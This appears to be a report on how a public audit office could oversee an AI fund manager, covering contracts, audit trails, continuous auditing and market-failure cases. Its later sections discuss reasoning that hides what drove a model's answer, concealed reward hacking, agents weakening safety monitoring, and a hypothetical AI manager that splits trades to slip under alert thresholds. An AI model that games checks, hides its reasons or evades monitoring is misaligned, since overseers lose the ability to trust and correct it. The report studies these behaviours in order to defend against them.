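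Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". The forms asked for performance results, but 21 contained none, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others gave figures that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

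The interviews suggest why suppliers did not answer the form fully. Many treated it as an advertisement because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. They also feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain anything suppliers told a government. Some could not have answered fully anyway, because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training data.

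The forms were voluntary and mostly public, so the study cannot show what the same companies would tell an auditor who had legal powers and a duty of secrecy. The companies would probably say more about their own work. But if the example fund's supplier rents its model from a larger developer, the audit office needs rights against the developer as well as legal powers over the supplier.

### The supplier's objections

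A supplier has good reasons to resist giving some of this access. One person Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed did not want to disclose the company's methods because "that's our edge". The fund would also lose if other traders learned those methods.

Secrecy laws answer much of this objection. Under the *Auditor-General Act 1997*, anyone who improperly discloses information from an audit faces up to two years in prison. The Auditor-General must also leave information out of a public report if publishing it would unfairly harm a company's commercial interests and be against the public interest. But the same rule prevents the Auditor-General from giving that information to parliament, even in private. Ministers can receive it in a confidential report, so they could learn more about the failings of a supplier they chose than the parliament that is supposed to hold them to account. The American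 law is better on this point, because although GAO must keep a record as confidential as the source agency does, the law does not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress.

Security is a harder problem, because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. The auditors do not need a copy of their own. A few with security clearance could work in a secure room at the supplier's premises, on computers without an internet connection, and leave with only their results. But the supplier would control the room and could show the auditors a better-behaved model than the one that trades. To prevent this, each time the supplier installs a new version, the fund could record the model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The auditors would calculate the fingerprint again in the secure room and rerun some past decisions to see whether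 the results match.

The supplier may also hold confidential data from other customers and may have used some of it in training. An auditor of a public fund should not read a private bank's trading plans, for example. The supplier could keep the fund's records separate from the start, and its staff could search the training data while auditors watched. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, contains a similar compromise. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) explain in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that a platform must give approved researchers the data they request or offer an effective alternative.

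All these arrangements fail if the supplier goes bankrupt or deletes an old model. Under an escrow agreement, an independent third party holds a copy of each version of the model, with the software needed to run it, and releases it to the auditors in circumstances the contract defines. Someone has to check periodically that the stored copy works.

The fund must settle the terms of audit access before it buys, while it can still choose another supplier. Once it depends on the system for 200,000 decisions a day, it cannot credibly threaten to leave. Some suppliers will charge more or refuse to bid. If audit access added a tenth to an annual fee of 1 billion, the extra 100 million would be only 0.0025% of the fund's assets. It would be more serious if every leading developer refused, because the fund would then have to accept a weaker model that it could audit, or let people make the decisions.

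### Relying on another auditor's work

Suppliers will also say that someone has already audited them. Public auditors often use other auditors' work, as Norway's audit office does with EY's. This saves money when the earlier audit covered the same question.

AI auditing is a new business without settled standards. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose that audits should have public criteria, trained and independent auditors, and at least partly public results. They distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditors test the system, from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditors check its evidence. They prefer indirect verification, partly because auditors who run their own tests may be poor judges of those tests' quality, but they concede that direct assessment may protect better against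 rubber-stamping. They work for a firm that performs such audits, and indirect verification is also more efficient for large jobs. An audit office should be wary of relying on indirect verification for the AI manager, because a supplier that chooses the tests can leave out those its system might fail.

Terzis and colleagues reviewed the audit duties in EU and British platform law and warned that large traditional audit firms could weaken those duties through standardised methods, tight deadlines and layers of subcontracting.

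More private audits are coming. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to produce technical documentation, which an approved outside body must audit for some uses. None of these schemes is designed to check whether an AI manager followed a particular fund's mandate.

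An audit office could reasonably rely on such an audit for general matters, such as how well a developer protects its weights. It would first need to know who paid the auditors, which version they examined and whether they would share their working papers. It would also need to consider the audit's age. American agencies must sometimes accept another federal agency's audit of a contractor's indirect costs if it is less than a year old, but a supplier could replace its model several times in a year. The office could also repeat a random sample of the tests. If 5% of a private auditor's results were wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one error.

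### Minimum contract clauses for the example fund

The example fund's contract would need at least these ten clauses:

1. **Direct rights.** The audit office may enforce these clauses itself, without permission from the fund or a minister.
2. **Records.** The supplier keeps the records listed in a schedule to the contract, gives them to the audit office within five working days of a request, and preserves them for ten years after the contract ends.
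3. **Testing.** The audit office may run its own cases on any version that has traded for the fund, with the same configuration. The supplier may not see the cases beforehand or use them in training.
4. **Instructions.** The audit office has immediate access to all settings and instructions, including earlier versions and the name of whoever requested each change.
5. **Evaluations.** The supplier hands over all its test results for the system, including those from tests that it abandoned.
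6. **Training data and weights.** The audit office may inspect these in a secure room within 30 days of giving written reasons.
7. **Other developers.** The supplier obtains the same rights from every company whose model it uses, and proves this before the fund signs.
8. **New versions.** No version may trade until the fund has recorded its fingerprint and an escrow agent has confirmed that the stored copy works.
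9. **Confidentiality.** Only named and cleared staff may see protected material. The supplier may ask the audit office not to publish a detail, but may not use confidentiality as a reason to withhold it from the auditors. An independent judge settles disputes within 14 days.
10. **Refusal.** If the supplier denies access, the fund stops paying its fee and bars the system from making new kinds of investment until access resumes.

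The last clause stops short of switching the system off, because the supplier would know that the threat was empty.

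## Reconstructing what an automated manager did and why

A contract can require a supplier to keep records, but someone has to decide which records auditors will need. An audit trail is a record complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct a decision and its causes. Stock market regulators already make automated traders keep parts of an audit trail, and two market failures show what a fuller trail would need to include.

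### Orders and clocks

The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, require firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. When investment firms report trades to regulators, they must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. A regulator can learn from this that a share purchase was selected by an algorithm, but can't learn the reason for the purchase.

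Investigators struggle to combine records from different firms if the firms' clocks disagree. A 2017 EU regulation allowed high-frequency traders' clocks to differ from official time by up to 100 microseconds, or a ten-thousandth of a second. American regulators allow much larger errors. In November 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed a tolerance of 50 milliseconds for most trading clocks and one second for clocks that record only manual events, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to keep records of their clock checks for three years.

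With a 50-millisecond tolerance, one clock could be 50 milliseconds ahead and another 50 behind, so events up to 100 milliseconds apart could appear in the wrong order. The example fund's AI manager makes one decision every 144 milliseconds on average over an eight-hour day. If its parts ran on computers with clocks this imprecise, an auditor could not always tell whether a warning arrived before or after the decision it should have stopped.

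### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost 573 points, or about 5.5%, in five minutes. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%, and one stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny.

Five days after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the SEC's chair could not name a single cause. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress that investigators had to examine more than 17 million share trades from one hour alone. Martens (2010), in *SEC Admits to Lacking Tools To Conduct Meaningful Investigations*, reported that they also had no single record that put trading on the 40 or more American platforms in time order. The system that regulators used to request data from brokers covered completed trades but not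 changed or cancelled orders. More than 100 SEC staff worked on the case, according to City AM's *SEC continues to hunt for 6 May flash crash cause*.

Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, took almost five months to reconstruct about 20 minutes of trading. They issued preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report dated 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

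*Market Structure* (Berman, 2011), by an SEC official who worked on the final report, summarises its account. A mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, at a pace that depended on how much other traders were buying and selling. These sales interacted with other algorithms until almost no buyers were left. Share prices followed the futures down, and the speed of the fall triggered automatic stops in the systems of market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. They withdrew their offers to trade more than 300 securities, but orders to sell kept arriving. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from their earlier levels, and the exchanges cancelled them.

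American prosecutors complicated this account in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the crash. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but economists who examined the order data found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They judged the official explanation consistent with the data, and also found previously unnoticed anomalies in market data feeds around the start of the crash and the recovery.

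More complete records would have revealed the suspicious orders sooner, but investigators would still have had to work out whether those orders mattered. Berman made a related point about 104 later incidents, many of them known as "mini flash crashes". In 17 of them the price jump coincided with news about the company, and he believed many others came from typing errors. Similar price charts had different causes, so regulators who misread them would have written the wrong rules.

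If share prices collapsed while the example fund's AI manager was selling, the fund's log would cover only the fund's own activity. The auditor would also need other traders' orders to judge how much of the fall the fund had caused.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the flash crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It adopted the rule in 2012, but the exchanges did not declare the CAT fully implemented until July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), every firm that handles an order reports when it receives, routes, changes, cancels or executes it, and attaches an identifier. The database links these identifiers so that a regulator can follow one order from the first broker to the final trade. This makes spoofing much easier to find, because the database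 also records the spoofer's orders that never became trades.

The database has cost much more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated the running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges initially approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The system handled 154 trillion events in 2024, roughly ten times the annual number of records in the original plan.

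The industry has also fought over who should pay. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the CAT cost of each trade equally among an exchange or similar body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

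Critics also feared that hackers or the government could misuse investors' personal details, and the SEC removed those details from the system in January 2026. Regulators must now request a customer's name separately.

*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the database itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. SEC chair Atkins expected the transition to last until late 2027 or beyond (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

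Cost would be a weaker objection at the example fund, which has to record only one manager's decisions rather than a whole market. If each of its 50 million yearly decisions required 10 megabytes, the log would grow by 500 terabytes a year, a modest amount for a fund with 4 trillion in assets. A bigger problem is that the CAT is designed to record what happens to an order, while an auditor of an AI manager also needs to know what happened before the order existed.

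### Knight Capital's missing update

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a program called Power Peg but left it on the computers that sent orders to exchanges. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function and did not retest Power Peg.

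In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on eight servers. The new code used the same on-off signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened. Seven servers then handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth activated the old program, whose check for when it had bought or sold enough no longer worked. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

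Senior staff saw the positions growing in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing ones came from. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there as well.

The trading records showed the size of the problem, as Knight's system had received 212 orders and sent out millions. To find the cause, investigators also needed to know what software was on each server, what the programmers had changed in 2005 and what the emails contained. An auditor with perfect records of every order, but no history of software updates, could have established only that Knight had made an unusual burst of trades.

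Knight's description of its controls was also incomplete and partly wrong, so staff had to correct it before they could review anything. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on controls for firms with direct market access.

### What an AI manager adds

Power Peg followed fixed instructions, so an engineer with the code could work out what it would do. An AI manager built on language models might reach a decision after reading documents, querying other programs and exchanging messages with other AI agents. Its log would need to contain at least the following:

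| Record | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model made the decision, and whether anyone had tested it |
| Instructions and settings | What the operator told the model to do, and who asked for the wording |
| Data seen | What a news story or price feed contained when the model read it |
| Tool calls | What the model asked other software to do, and what came back, including errors |
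| Messages between agents | Which agent first suggested the trade, and what it left out |
| Randomness | Whether the model would make the same choice again |
| Overrides | Which decisions a person or an automatic limit changed or blocked |

The log needs a copy of the data the AI manager used, because the data behind a link can change. If the manager acted on wrong sales figures that a company published on Monday and corrected on Tuesday, an auditor who followed the link a year later would see the corrected figures and wrongly conclude that the manager had ignored them.

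Language models usually choose each word partly by chance. An operator can record the random numbers or set the model to always choose the most likely word, but the results may still vary because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together. Horace He and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one model the same question 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the underlying calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. The fund could require this method for its largest decisions.

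Records should also cover what the people around the model did. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that explanations of a model often miss the problem, which may lie in why an organisation bought a system or how its staff used it. They want records of the whole process, from commissioning the system to investigating its effects. The missing update at Knight supports their argument, since an explanation of the trading program would not have included the technician's failure to install it.

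They also warn that too much information can hide what matters. An auditor given 500 terabytes without an index would be little better off than one given nothing. The fund could borrow the CAT's solution and give each decision an identifier that links all its documents, messages and orders.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose the example fund's AI manager sells its entire holding in a ferry company. The log contains these entries:

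- **08:40** A research agent reads the company's annual report and two news stories. One story reports that the company is suing the transport ministry over harbour fees.
- **08:41** The research agent tells a second agent, which manages the portfolio, that the company must repay 2 billion of debt next year.
- **08:42** The portfolio agent calls a valuation program, which returns 46 per share. The market price is 50.
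- **08:43** The portfolio agent decides to sell 6 million shares. Its written reasoning gives the debt as the main reason.
- **08:43** An automatic check finds the sale within the fund's limits. No person intervenes.
- **09:00 to 11:00** A broker sells the shares at an average price of 48.50, for 291 million in total.

An auditor can do three things with this log. The first is *replaying* the decision, which means running the same model version on the same inputs. The auditor does this 100 times, and the AI manager sells in 92 of the runs. This is good evidence that the log contains what the decision depended on, but the auditor still does not know which part of the log mattered.

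*Explaining* the decision means giving the reasons for it. The log already contains a sensible explanation, the debt, and a hurried auditor might stop there.

*Testing* means changing one thing and running the decision again. When the auditor deletes every mention of the debt, the AI manager still sells in 90 of 100 runs. When the auditor restores the debt and deletes the story about the lawsuit, it sells in only 14. The settings also contain a three-week-old instruction to reduce holdings in companies with legal disputes. When the auditor restores the story and deletes that instruction, the manager sells in 12. The lawsuit and the instruction together drove the sale, although the written reasoning mentions neither.

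The instruction may be reasonable, since lawsuits are expensive. But the auditor sees from the record of changes which employee added it, and learns that someone at the transport ministry telephoned that employee the same morning. No log can show what the ministry wanted, so the auditor has to question both people.

Such tests can mislead. If the debt and the lawsuit had each been enough to cause the sale, deleting only one would not have changed the decision, and the auditor might have dismissed both. Deleting them together would correct this mistake. The tests are also slow. This one sale took 400 runs, so an audit office could examine only a small sample of decisions this way.

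### Whether written reasoning reflects the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text would be the easiest part of the log to read, but experiments have shown that it can omit what led to the answer, as in the ferry sale.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, tested two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

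In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. An AI manager that learned to exploit weak valuations might likewise never mention doing so.

Models can give misleading reasons even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models consistently gave the same answer to both questions and invented arguments for each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

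Other evidence is more encouraging. In 2025 the research group METR repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the models almost always disclosed them. Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, tested whether models could shape their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. A model with so little control over its reasoning would struggle to disguise a complicated plan there.

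The written reasoning is therefore most useful for understanding complicated decisions and least useful for detecting simple biases, such as a slight preference for the supplier's customers, because a model can act on those without writing anything down. Newer models may also behave differently from the ones in these experiments. An auditor should treat the reasoning like a witness statement, by reading it for leads and testing the important ones.

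### Who should keep the log

An operator with something to hide could edit the log before the auditor arrived, and an AI manager with access to the files might do the same. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The AI manager should therefore be unable to change or delete its own records.

The operator can make the log tamper-evident, so that any later change leaves a trace, by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone rewrote the reason for the ferry sale, that entry's fingerprint would no longer match the one in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the operator would also have to send the latest fingerprint to the audit office every minute. The altered log would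 then conflict with the audit office's copy, which the operator could not change.

The fingerprints would reveal a change to the log but could not restore the original entries. The audit office, or an archive independent of both the operator and the supplier, would need its own full copy of the log and would have to receive each entry within minutes. A copy made at the end of the year would include any changes the operator had made in the meantime.

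None of this would expose an entry that was false or missing from the start. Auditors can catch missing trades by comparing the log with the records of brokers and of the bank that holds the fund's shares. But brokers would have no record of a decision to keep a share, because it produces no trade. To cover these decisions, a computer outside the operator's control could number every request on its way to the AI manager, and the auditor could check the log for missing numbers.

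## Auditing all year round or once a year

An audit office that received log entries within minutes could test the AI manager's decisions the same day. Most public audits take far longer. A fund closes its accounts at the end of the year, auditors examine them over the following months, the office publishes its report, and the public accounts committee then holds a hearing.

In 2025, Brazil's federal court of accounts, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), gave its opinion on the president's 2024 accounts to help Congress judge them (TCU, 2026). Norway's central bank agreed to an uncapped fee in autumn 2008, but the audit office did not publish its criticism until 2010.

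Suppose a wrong setting makes the example fund's AI manager overpay slightly for what it buys, costing the fund 0.01 basis points of its assets each trading day. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the daily loss is a millionth of 4 trillion, or 4 million. Over a year of 250 trading days, the fund loses 1 billion. If nobody notices until the audit report comes out at the end of the following June, the loss reaches 1.5 billion. An auditor who caught the fault in five days would limit the loss to 20 million.

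An annual financial audit might never find this fault, because auditors look for material errors and 1 billion is only 0.025% of the fund's assets. Checking individual purchases would not help much either, since 4 million a day spread over 200,000 decisions is only 20 per decision. Nor would the fault show in the fund's returns, because a fund this size could easily gain or lose 20 billion in a day, 5,000 times as much. But an automated comparison of every trade's price with the market price at that moment could reveal a shift in the average difference.

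This would be an example of continuous auditing, in which automated audit tests run as transactions happen or soon after.

### The Bell Laboratories system

AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company, developed an early system for continuous auditing. Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, published in 1991 and reprinted in 2018, describes how the system helped the company's internal auditors check large computer systems that kept no paper records.

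Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explained the method using telephone bills. The software copied reports that the billing system already produced for managers and sent them to a separate audit computer. There it extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of errors and the total amount billed. It then checked that the amount billed equalled the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held over. If the difference exceeded a threshold, the software raised an alarm.

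The example fund could use a similar rule for its shares. If it owns 10 million shares in a company in the morning, buys 2 million and sells 500,000, the bank that holds its shares should report 11.5 million in the evening. If the bank reports 11.4 million, someone has to explain the missing 100,000. A computer could run this test every night for every company in the fund.

Vasarhelyi recommended at least four levels of alarm:

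- minor alarms about faults in the audit system itself
- operational alarms for the managers who run the audited system
- more serious alarms that call in an auditor to investigate
- alarms that warn the auditors and top management of a crisis.

With this method, tests that auditors would normally perform once a year run every day. It costs more to set up than a traditional audit, partly because the auditors have to collect knowledge of the system from many people. Vasarhelyi also thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set good thresholds. The operator of a new AI manager would certainly lack them, because nobody would know how the system behaves in a market crash until it had been through one.

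The operator would also have its own alarms. Vasarhelyi distinguished auditing, which looks at events afterwards, from monitoring, which lets managers step in promptly. When audit tests run within minutes, it is more useful to distinguish the two by who controls the tests. An operator mainly wants to correct the trade, and it can loosen its thresholds when the alarms become a nuisance. An audit office sets its thresholds independently and asks why the operator's controls missed the problem.

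The office can also test whether anyone responds to the operator's alarms. At Knight Capital, where staff ignored warning emails, a program that counted unanswered warnings might have alerted someone before the market opened.

### Screening tenders in Brazil

Since early 2017 TCU has used a program called Alice to check public purchases. The program reads hundreds of tender notices a day and emails auditors about signs of irregularities, according to TCU's *Artificial Intelligence boosts productivity in the Federal Court of Accounts*. Because the auditors see a tender before the government signs a contract, the agency can still correct it.

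TCU's *Relatório de acompanhamento sobre as aquisições de bens e serviços de tecnologia* gives the results for technology purchases between March 2023 and February 2024. The auditors examined 196 tenders worth 5.3 billion reais. They sent agencies 84 emails asking for more information and held 28 video meetings. After hearing about the risks, 53 organisations withdrew or suspended 61 of the tenders. The court ruled on the audit in July 2024, according to TCU's *Acompanhamento de aquisições de bens e serviços de TI*. The agencies had already stopped the faulty tenders by then.

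TCU put the financial benefit at 310 million reais. The court was assessing its own work, and not all of the benefit came from Alice, because the auditors also searched databases, followed the news and drew on earlier cases.

The software could read far more tenders than the team's three auditors could investigate, and at times they could not analyse every open tender. They generally ignored purchases below 2 million reais and skipped some larger ones that seemed less risky.

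The auditors also found suspicious prices they could not explain. Three public bodies had bought similar data storage from the same supplier, at prices ranging from 766 to 3,280 reais per terabyte. The largest systems by far had the lowest price, which may explain some of the difference. But the bids did not list the main components in enough detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had overpaid. Similarly, an alarm at the example fund could show that the AI manager had paid an unusual price, but not whether the price was wrong.

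### False alarms and rare errors

Some of Alice's alerts waste auditors' time. In *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, Dantas and Martins studied its use at the CGU, the Brazilian government's internal auditor, which originally built the program. They checked 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology companies and found 13 unfounded, including ones about light bulbs and lift maintenance. The sample was small and not random, so the share of all alerts that are unfounded could be very different.

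A newer version, Alice 360, uses language models to find comparable purchases and flag high prices. *Alice360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, reports a precision of 94.1% in a limited pilot. But the testers checked whether the items the system found were comparable, so the figure does not show how many alerts revealed overpricing.

Auditors can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold, but they then miss more errors. TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) recommends a high threshold, such as 1 million reais, for offices with few investigators. A threshold of 10,000 reais would cover many more purchases but produce more alerts than a small team could handle.

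At the example fund, an alarm that wrongly flagged 0.1% of decisions would produce 200 false alerts a day. If each took two hours to investigate, they would occupy 50 full-time auditors, a tenth of the office. If one decision in 10,000 were faulty, or 20 a day, and the alarm caught 16 of them, the auditors would receive 216 alerts a day, 93% of them false. After a few months, they might stop reading the alerts carefully.

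Alarms also miss errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. Auditors can look for these by examining a random sample of decisions. If one decision in 10,000 is faulty, each decision they pick has a 0.9999 chance of being sound, and the chance that all *n* decisions in a sample are sound is 0.9999ⁿ. That falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000, so a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty decision, though the auditors still have to recognise the fault.

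Auditors who spread a sample of 30,000 decisions over a year would check 120 a day. At two hours each, this would take another 30 auditors. It is a slow way to find a new fault, because the auditors would have only a 6% chance of picking at least one faulty decision in the first week. An alarm with the right rule could find the same fault on the first day.

### When the auditor starts to manage

The main objection to continuous auditing is that an auditor who watches live and can intervene becomes part of the management, and later has to audit its own work. Suppose an auditor sees the example fund's AI manager begin to sell 2 billion of shares in a bank and calls the operator to question the sale. The operator cancels it, and the shares then fall by 30%. The fund loses 600 million that it would have kept by selling, and the operator can blame the auditor. If the auditor had kept quiet and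 the sale had gone badly, the operator could have argued that the audit office watched and did not object.

Brazil's experience gives this objection some support. When TCU asked agencies for feedback, one university praised the auditors for their valuable consultancy (*consultoria*). A court that had given such advice might find it awkward to criticise the resulting contract. *Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção em compras* (Menezes, 2021) looked at the tenders that Alice flagged for TCU from 2017 to 2020. The court had prevented 291 million reais of improper spending, but few officials had been held liable for fraud or corruption. Alerts let managers correct or cancel a tender before any money was lost, which also helped protect them from proceedings.

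An auditor who says nothing while the fund loses 4 million a day would also be hard to defend. INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration* says audits should reveal problems early enough for someone to correct them. The audit office can do this without taking over the operator's job if it reports facts and leaves the decision to the operator. For example, it could tell the operator that borrowing has reached 10.4% of assets when the limit is 10%, but not which shares to sell. The operator would have to answer in writing, and the law could state that the auditor's silence never counts as approval.

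This separation would be imperfect. The Brazilian managers decided for themselves to withdraw their tenders, but the court that questioned them can punish officials, and some may have felt they had no choice. The audit office could also give the annual audit to people who had not handled the alerts, but they would still work for the same head, who might not want to publish a report showing that the office had missed a warning in March.

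### Choosing when to audit

An audit office can audit continuously and still carry out an annual audit. The table compares four ways to time a check and shows which of the example fund's risks each one suits.

| Timing | What happens | Risks it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The AI manager waits until someone agrees | Rare decisions that are hard to reverse, such as leaving an industry or installing a new model | It causes delay, and whoever approves shares the responsibility |
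| Live alerts | Software tests every decision and reports problems at once | Errors that a clear rule can catch, such as excess borrowing, missing shares or high trading costs | False alarms take up auditors' time |
| Triggered audit | A particular event starts a full investigation | Suspected fraud, secret instructions and sudden large losses | Nothing happens if nobody chose the right trigger |
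| Annual review | Auditors examine the whole year together | Accounts, strategy and value for money | Losses can continue until the report appears |

INTOSAI recognises that prior approval by an audit office can prevent damage, but warns that it creates too much work and blurs responsibility. It leaves each country to decide whether to use prior approval, but considers auditing afterwards indispensable in every case. At the example fund, the board should give prior approval instead. For instance, any sale worth more than 1% of the fund (40 billion) could require the board's approval. The auditors would later check that the board had approved each of these sales before the sale began, and what information the board had used.

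Live alerts are a poor way to deal with suspected misconduct. If an employee had changed the AI manager's settings as a favour to a minister, alerting the operator would give the two of them time to agree on a story. The audit office should keep such an alert to itself and begin a triggered audit. It would accept some further losses while it collected evidence, so the law would need to limit how long it could wait. Five days of the trading fault would cost 20 million, but a secret instruction to buy shares in failing companies could cost much more.

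Annual review suits questions that take time to answer. Alebrahim (2026), in *Digital Governance and Technological Innovation in Performance Audits*, describes performance auditing as moving from retrospective towards real-time analysis. Real-time analysis makes sense for finding unusual payments, but it could do harm if auditors applied it to an investment strategy, because a sensible purchase can lose money for several years. An AI manager whose strategy was reviewed every week might come to favour investments that look good quickly.

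### When the manager learns the alarms

People who know what triggers an alert can avoid triggering it. TCU's published report gives the threshold of 2 million reais, so an agency could split a purchase of 3 million into two of 1.5 million to attract less attention. The auditors reduced this risk by also examining some smaller purchases they considered risky.

An AI manager could learn to do the same without anyone telling it the threshold. Suppose the audit office's software flags every purchase above 1 billion, and the operator counts each alert as a mistake when it retrains the system. The AI manager makes many decisions a day, so it has many chances to learn that it can buy the same shares without triggering an alert by making two purchases of 600 million instead of one of 1.2 billion.

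The audit office could make this harder by changing the threshold at random every day, for example between 700 million and 1.3 billion, and by adding up purchases of the same shares over several weeks. It could also check whether the number of purchases drops sharply just above the threshold. If the AI manager made 60 purchases of between 900 million and 1 billion in a year but only three of between 1 billion and 1.1 billion, it had probably learned where the threshold was. The daily random sample of 120 decisions would also help, because the AI manager can't learn to avoid a random choice.

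The operator should also be barred from using the number of audit alerts to train the system. Some alerts reveal real mistakes that the system should learn from, but the operator could correct those one at a time and record each change. The operator would still need to know every limit in the mandate, so the audit office could keep only its own tests secret, such as how close the fund must come to a limit before an auditor investigates.

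## Testing the judgment of a manager more capable than its auditors

An AI manager that stays within every limit and triggers no alarm may still invest badly. Auditors therefore have to assess its judgment, even though it may know far more about investing than they do. They already face this problem with human experts. Few auditors are geologists, for example, but they still have to check an oil company's valuation of its reserves.

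### How auditors check an expert's estimate

*ISA 540 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, sets the rules for auditing accounting estimates, which are amounts that nobody can observe directly. INTOSAI's *GUID 2900 Guidance to the financial auditing standards* (2021) lists a version for public audit offices, and a Philippine council reprints the full text in its *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*. Auditors must use at least one of three approaches: look at what happened after the valuation date, test how management made the estimate, or make their own estimate.

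Suppose the example fund owns most of an unlisted battery maker, and the AI manager values the whole company at 20 billion on 31 December. It forecasts that the company will pay its owners 1 billion next year and that this payment will grow by 4% a year, and it assumes that investors want a 9% annual return for the risk. The usual formula divides next year's payment by the required return minus the growth rate, so the value is 1 billion / (0.09 − 0.04), or 20 billion.

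In February, before the audit ends, another shareholder sells a tenth of the company for 1.7 billion, which values the whole company at 17 billion. The standard requires auditors to consider whether conditions have changed since the valuation date, for example because a rival opened a factory in January. If nothing has changed, the sale is good evidence for a financial audit, because the accounts should show roughly what a buyer would pay. It is weaker evidence of the AI manager's judgment, since the buyer may have known less about batteries than the manager did. Most unlisted companies have no such sale in the months before an audit report, and the example fund is so large that there are few independent buyers.

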